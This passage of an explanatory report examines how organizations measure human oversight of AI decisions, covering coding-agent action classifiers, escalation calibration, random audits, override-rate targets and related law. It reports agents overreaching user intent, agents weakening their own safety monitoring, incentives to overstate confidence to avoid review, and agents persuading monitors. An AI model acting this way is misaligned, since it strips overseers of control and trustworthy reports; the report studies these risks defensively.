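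Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

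Anthropic accepted more misses because using both stages blocks far fewer actions. If 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are overreaching, the fast stage alone would block about 8,600 actions and miss seven overreaching ones. Both stages together would block about 480 and miss 17. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the size of the human queue as a factor in where to set an alarm.

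If a person reviewed all 480 blocks, they should reverse about 400 of them, or 83%. A reversal rate this high can occur even with a good classifier, because harmless actions are so much more common than overreaching ones that a 0.4% false alarm rate produces most of the blocks.

In auto mode, however, the agent usually finds another way after a block, so it asks the user about only some blocked actions. Most of the requests that users still see follow a block, so they are probably riskier on average than ordinary prompts. A user who refuses a third of them may be no stricter than one who refuses 3% of ordinary prompts. A company that adopts auto mode midyear therefore can't compare its override rates from before and after.

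Cursor, a competing coding tool, uses a similar design called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that lists of allowed commands and a sandbox handle most actions, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier can open files in the project, for example to see what a script does before the agent runs it. As in auto mode, a blocked action goes back to the agent with an explanation.

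Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. The 4% includes justified blocks, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% covers only harmless actions, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean that Cursor's classifier is ten times as strict.

Gomes and McPeak tested their classifier on 6,122 labeled examples from about 12 hours of internal work, plus invented cases of dangerous behavior that is rare in normal use. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear. This test is useful for any triage system, because when verdicts vary between runs, chance partly decides which cases a person sees. Gomes and McPeak report how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but they give no miss rate, so readers can't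 tell how much harm gets past it.

### When the AI influences its own review

In both designs, a separate classifier judges the agent's proposed actions. The agent has more influence over which cases people see when it chooses which ones to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, told them how accurate their prediction was likely to be, and asked them to act on it or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-nano escalated about half of its cases when the likely accuracy was 91%. GPT-5-mini escalated that often only when the likely accuracy fell to 53%.

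When the models had no information about their accuracy, they behaved as if they overestimated it in 66% of the combinations of model and task conditions. These were small or older models, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But neither size nor model family predicted how cautious a model would be, which suggests that organizations should test each new version. Replacing one model with another could halve the number of escalations even if both make the same number of mistakes.

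Clear instructions can help a model decide when to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice 87% of the time, up from 65%.

Using one model to propose and another to score also helps. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models became less overconfident when the researchers presented a model's answer as if the user had written it. An agent that is rated higher for finishing work without interruptions also has an incentive to avoid review by reporting high confidence, and a separate scorer reduces the effect of that incentive.

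Separation achieves little if the agent can change the review system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring they worked under. The agent should therefore be unable to edit the escalation threshold or the software that applies it.

Even when a case reaches a person, the AI may have written the summary they read. Anthropic addresses a version of this problem by hiding the agent's messages from the auto mode classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. The classifier sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the overreach test. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier caught the most overreach but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

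A company could treat its human reviewers the same way. A manager would first see the original request, the proposed order and the suppliers' quotes, and could read the agent's argument afterwards. This takes longer than reading a summary, so it probably makes sense only for cases that triage has flagged as important.

Companies can also triage cases by how much is at stake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that people should still review irreversible or high-impact actions, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A rule that sends every dismissal to a person works regardless of how confident the AI is. It will lower the override rate if most dismissals are sound, but that is no reason to drop the rule.

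### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

The most direct way to find errors the AI makes with high confidence is to have people review a random sample of the cases that triage would let through without review. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) explain why some random checking is necessary in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. A triage system gets information about whether a decision was wrong only if someone reviews it. If people see only the uncertain cases, the system gets no information about errors in the others, so it can't correct a threshold that is too low.

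Their simplest method has people review every case where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, plus a fixed share of the cases above it. Suppose a company wants no more than 10% of the AI's errors to escape review, and it checks 5% of the cases above the threshold. Each error found in those checks represents about 20 errors, 19 of which nobody saw. The target allows only two of the 20 to escape, so the method raises the threshold by 17 small steps, one for each excess error. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The threshold settles when reviewers find about 170 errors below it for every one they find in the random checks. At that point, about 19 of every 190 errors escape, or 10%.

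The method works even if the AI's confidence scores are useless, but people would then have to review about 90% of all cases. The method is also less dependable when errors are rare. With 230 errors and a 5% checking rate, the mathematical guarantee allows the share of errors that escape to differ from the target by at least 9 percentage points.

Gibbs and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. If 10% of errors escape review and reviewers catch 70% of the rest, 37% of errors get through. The random checks have the same weakness, because a reviewer who misses a confident error will make the threshold look safer than it is. Organizations may want to give the randomly checked cases to a slower, more careful reviewer, as in the audits described earlier.

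Random checks take a lot of work for the number of errors they find. In the worked example, where people review only the 500 least certain decisions, the other 9,500 contain 130 errors. Checking 5% of them adds 475 reviews, nearly doubling the workload, and finds at most six or seven errors on average. Checking 1% adds only 95 reviews, but there is about a 27% chance that the sample contains no errors. A company can spread the work by checking a few cases every week and combining the results over several months, but it will take longer to notice a sudden change.

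Reviewers who know a case comes from the confident group may expect it to be fine. The company can avoid this by mixing the random cases into the normal queue without labeling them. But this lowers the share of errors in the queue from 20% to about 11%, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer.

The company should also calculate a separate override rate for the random cases. If it adds the 475 checks to the 500 normal reviews, the combined rate will fall from 14% to about 7.6%, entirely because the company improved its oversight.

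Random sampling can't find a decision that the AI never proposed. If an agent always renews the company's contracts and never proposes ending one, the sample will contain only renewals, each of which may look reasonable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people, mainly to maintain their skills and engagement. This could also reveal options the agent leaves out. If managers handled one contract in 20 from the beginning and ended a quarter of them, the company would have a reason to ask why the agent never proposed ending any.

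## Cases where the override rate became a target or a legal test

Managers who can see an override rate can also reward or punish people for it. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

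A target for overrides can be a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling suppresses justified overrides. In the opening example, reviewers overrode 7.9% of decisions, and 7 points of that were justified. If their company told them to stay below 4%, they would have to let through at least three more errors in every 100 decisions, even if they stopped making unjustified overrides. Uncaught errors would rise from 3% of decisions to at least 6%.

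A minimum override rate encourages reviewers to override for show. At Organization A in the same example, the AI gets only 150 of 10,000 decisions (1.5%) wrong, and reviewers make about 105 justified overrides and 98 unjustified ones. If the company then demands an override rate of 5%, reviewers must make about 300 more overrides. Only 45 errors are left to find, and the reviewers have already missed those once. If all the extra overrides fall on correct decisions and each one introduces an error, about 440 decisions will be wrong after review, compared with 150 without any review. Reviewers could avoid this harm by making trivial changes, such as reducing an order of 400 chairs to 398, but the override log would then be useless.

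### naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays

The best-documented ceiling comes from naviHealth, a company that the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. naviHealth manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with 6 million earlier patients. Case managers run the algorithm, gather the medical records and decide whether to ask for more days. A physician employed by naviHealth makes the final decision.

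Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents on how naviHealth judged its case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the target fell to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined for missing it, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet her goals, which included this target and paperwork deadlines.

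The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. A case manager could therefore get one patient five extra days only if the others together used at least four fewer days than allotted. The 2023 figure also included patients who soon went back to hospital. If one of the ten got worse and went back after two days instead of staying the predicted ten, the case manager's score would improve and eight days would be freed for the others.

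A target like this also makes the algorithm look accurate, because staff who have to match its predictions will keep actual stays close to them whether or not patients are ready to leave. The shortened stays could then enter the database and lower later predictions, although naviHealth has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happens.

UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to refuse care. It said that medical directors make the adverse decisions and follow Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. Ross and Herman relied on a small number of former employees, whose accounts may not be typical. But the company does not seem to dispute that the target existed, and a target can influence staff even if nobody loses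 their job solely for missing it.

Other evidence suggests the physicians' review was sometimes weak. In 2021 case managers complained that a physician kept rejecting their requests for more care. According to internal messages that Ross and Herman saw, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said that naviHealth trains its physicians to read every document and that the company didn't know of the complaint. If case managers stop asking for extra days, physicians will have fewer disagreements to settle, and a log of the physicians' decisions won't include the requests that case managers chose not to make.

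Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law blocked several of their claims, but their contract claims survive. According to UnitedHealth's policy documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, but the plaintiffs say an algorithm did. In March the court ordered the company to hand over records on the performance, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company must also hand over documents from its AI review board, but not the algorithm's source code.

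No court has decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all of them. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 2027, but in September 2026 the court asked both sides to propose later deadlines.

The court also mentioned a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth. The algorithm's own effect is unclear, because the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

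Targets that don't measure overrides can have the same effect. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when they differed. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. An AI-staffed organization could accidentally discourage proper review in the same way if it paid managers for the number of proposals they cleared each day.

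### Limits on overrides in juvenile detention

A ceiling on the override rate can also have a good purpose. When police in the United States arrest a child, officials in many places use a points system to decide whether to hold the child until the court hearing. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide from the children's charity the Annie E. Casey Foundation, recommends detention only when a child might reoffend before the hearing or fail to appear. In Virginia's version of the points system, a violent felony scores 15 points, which is enough for detention. A burglary scores 7, but an official can still override the score and detain the child.

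Reformers have often treated an override rate of about 15–20% as the most a jurisdiction should accept. They worry mainly that officials who can override whenever they like will bring back the habits the tool was meant to end. According to the Casey Foundation's guide, some people who help design these tools still want to lock children up to "teach them a lesson".

According to Voices for Children, an advocacy group, Nebraska detained 1,191 young people between September 2013 and August 2014. In 578 of those cases, about half, the detention overrode a score that called for release.

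Frequent overrides also make it harder to tell whether the tool works. A report for the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) said that the tool appeared to predict accurately, but that a 45% override rate affected this finding. As with bail, nobody saw how the detained children would have behaved if released. They may have been riskier than their scores suggested, in which case the officers were right and the tool looks better than it is. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, calls the power to override essential but says that little is known about how overrides affect these tools' accuracy.

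The officers' reasons would be more useful than a ceiling if they had recorded them well, because a ceiling would discourage overrides equally, whatever the reason. In Nebraska, officers gave "other" as the reason for 65.8% of the overrides that led to detention, and most often added that the child might flee. Tools of this kind usually give points for earlier failures to appear, so some officers may have counted the same fact twice. Another 11.7% happened because a parent would not take the child home, a problem that a place in a shelter might solve but a better prediction would not.

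Officers can also get around a ceiling by changing the score. Many of the tools let them add points for aggravating circumstances. In Virginia, a child accused of a weapons felony starts with 12 points and needs three more to reach the threshold for detention. An officer who has used up their overrides could look harder for reasons to add those three points, much as Polish counsellors chose answers that produced the profile they wanted. The decision would be logged as agreement with the tool.

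The effect of limiting overrides depends on whom the overrides benefit. In Nebraska the overrides put children in detention, so a ceiling would have protected the children. At naviHealth the target limited requests for more care, so it protected the insurer's budget at the patients' expense. An AI-staffed organization that wants a limit should at least count overrides in a person's favor separately from overrides against them. A ceiling on how often managers can dismiss someone the AI recommended keeping is much easier to defend than a ceiling on how often they can keep someone it recommended dismissing.

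### Self-driving cars and the race to report fewer takeovers

Since the mid-2010s, California has required companies that test self-driving cars there with a safety driver to report each year how often the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. These disengagement reports are public, and journalists used them to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement, although the regulator had never designed the figure as a score.

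The rule let companies decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google said in its first report that its drivers took over many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported only 341 disengagements. Apple at first counted every takeover, and its cars averaged about one per mile. In July 2018 it began to count only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved that summer, but a change that large and sudden must have come in large part from the new definition.

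Small numbers made the rankings even less reliable. For 2019, Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo one per 13,219, which put Baidu ahead. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles. With so few disengagements, Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Companies could also improve their figures by driving on easier roads.

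The most serious problem was that safety drivers had an incentive to delay taking over, because taking over too early added to the count. A driver who waits to see what the car does may hit someone. Waymo and its competitor Cruise publicly criticized the measure in 2020, though they had an interest in avoiding unflattering comparisons. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed to replace the disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. These events are closer to what the public cares about, and counting them gives safety drivers less reason to delay taking over, though companies would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

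### When only rejections need a reason

An employer can discourage overrides without setting a target override rate. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases its staff should pursue and what they should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through a freedom of information request. In 2024 The Guardian reported that officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing, while those who accepted one did not. The Home Office said that a person remained responsible for every decision.

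Requiring reviewers to explain overrides helps managers find faults in the tool and discourages arbitrary overrides, the kind that worried reformers in juvenile detention. But it also makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it, as the duty to justify changes did in Polish employment offices. An organization could keep the benefits and reduce the bias toward acceptance by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances. If reviewers didn't know in advance which acceptances they would have to explain, they would have some reason to look at all of them.

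No published figures show how often Home Office staff rejected the recommendations or how often the recommendations were wrong, so it is unclear how much the rule affected them.

### When routine acceptance counts as automation

European law gives organizations a reason to want more overrides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

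The restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if a person takes part in the decision, so companies have an incentive to involve someone. EU data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a computer's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

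The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Baum and Laux explain, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan. In an AI-staffed organization, an agent that ranks job applicants could similarly be the real decision-maker if managers nearly always hire the top-ranked applicant.

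The UK uses a similar test but restricts fewer decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Most such decisions are lawful if the organization tells people about them and lets them object and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

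Because of the second condition in the UK guidance, a reviewer who overrides 1% of an accurate AI's decisions can still meet the standard if there is evidence of their work, such as their notes or their results on planted errors. But collecting that evidence takes more effort than adding a few overrides to a log, so a company worried about a lawsuit might ask its managers to reject a decision now and then. None of these laws sets a minimum override rate, which is probably a good thing.

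A 2025 paper by the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, suggests that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should presume that the system is making the decisions and apply effective oversight to it. The paper does not offer this as a legal interpretation. Its example is VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers judged cases for themselves.

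The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit their role. A performance target can undermine that freedom and those intentions even when the software has a working "reject" button. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, but doesn't say what they should be.

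### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the law treats as high-risk, including many that affect hiring, dismissal, credit and public benefits. An AI agent that orders chairs would probably not be covered, but one that recommends firing someone would be. The system's maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

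- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

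These duties concern what people are able to do, so an override rate of zero or 20% doesn't by itself show whether an organization complies. Baum and Laux think this is the main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR. Many people read Article 22 as a test of whether a person was a necessary part of the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether someone outside the process is prepared and able to correct it. An override rate doesn't count the work of someone who watches carefully and rightly leaves a decision alone, but Baum and Laux point out that this person is still doing their job.

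One employee can hold both roles, for example by approving each dismissal and also monitoring whether the system recommends too many. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. Someone who has approved 50 dismissals may be reluctant to report that the system that recommended them was faulty.

Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A delay would not affect the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

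In 2023 the US agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that, under its rules, an insurer could not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A court could check whether an insurer followed these rules in a single case without knowing how often it departed from the algorithm.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

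Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, questioned this whole approach in 2022 after examining 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person.

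Green proposes that an agency first be required to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. For an AI-staffed organization, this would mean measuring the AI's error rate and the reviewers' hit rate before giving the AI a new kind of decision, instead of waiting for the override log to show how the oversight is working.

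The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns that using people as the last safeguard can legitimize defective systems, and recommends public evaluation and approval of systems before they are used. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its makers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

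In 2023, Laux responded to Green's concerns by asking how to design oversight that assumes reviewers will sometimes fail or have bad motives. As the EDPS summarizes it, organizations would justify each system in detail, rotate their overseers, have several people decide together, limit each body's powers, let affected people go to court, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Rotation would make it harder for a reviewer to grow comfortable with an AI or for an AI to learn one reviewer's habits. Laux admits that these measures wouldn't make AI risk-free.

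Such a design may also fail if everyone involved shares the same bias. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research center in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. The researchers designed one AI to reduce discrimination and another without that aim. People were no more likely to follow the fairer one, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A second reviewer from the same company might well have made the same choices.

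The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price give reasons for human review that don't depend on catching errors, including that a person can explain a decision, treat the people it affects with dignity, take responsibility for it or slow things down. These are good reasons to have a manager tell someone that they have lost their job, but they do little to justify trusting a tool that makes too many mistakes, so they don't really answer Green's point about legitimacy.

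Green may be too pessimistic about people's ability to catch errors. In the audits described earlier, child-welfare workers rejected many false labels, and some bail judges did better than the algorithm. But we know this only because researchers checked, which supports Green's demand for evidence. The strongest objection to the proposal is the work it requires. A small company can't hold a public review for every new agent, and a test from January may no longer apply after the AI changes in March. Reserving the full process for decisions such as benefits and dismissals would make it more practical.

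### Rules of thumb

ThinkTech's guide *Overreliance on AI* says that an override rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping if some disagreement is expected, but that it could also mean the AI is very accurate.

That caveat undermines most of the rule. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions will have an override rate below 5% whenever the AI's error rate is below about 5.8%. An organization with an accurate AI would therefore trigger the alarm permanently, but a reviewer who rejects 6% of decisions at random would never trigger it. VioGén's users overrode it 5% of the time, which is exactly the threshold, and the rule is no help in judging that case.

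The rule also produces false alarms when a manager reviews few proposals. A manager who reviews 40 proposals a month and overrides 7% of them in the long run will fall below 5% in about 22% of months by chance.

ThinkTech suggests comparing the override rate with a baseline from the first months of use, when reviewers were probably more alert. This is better than a universal number because it allows for differences between kinds of work, but it still can't show whether the rate fell because the AI improved or because reviewers checked less carefully. An organization could solve this by changing the dates on some of the original proposals and mixing them into the same reviewers' normal queue a year later. The AI's mistakes in those proposals are the same as before, so if reviewers now override half as many, either they have become less watchful or the organization's standards have changed.

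The override rate is easy to monitor, and a sudden change in it is still a reason to investigate, as long as nobody's pay depends on the rate. If reviewers know that a rate below 5% will get them into trouble, they can easily override enough decisions to stay above it. The organization could instead respond to a low rate by auditing accepted decisions or planting errors, and reward reviewers for what they catch in those tests. Reviewers can game these measures too, but it is harder to fake catching an error when someone else knows where it is.
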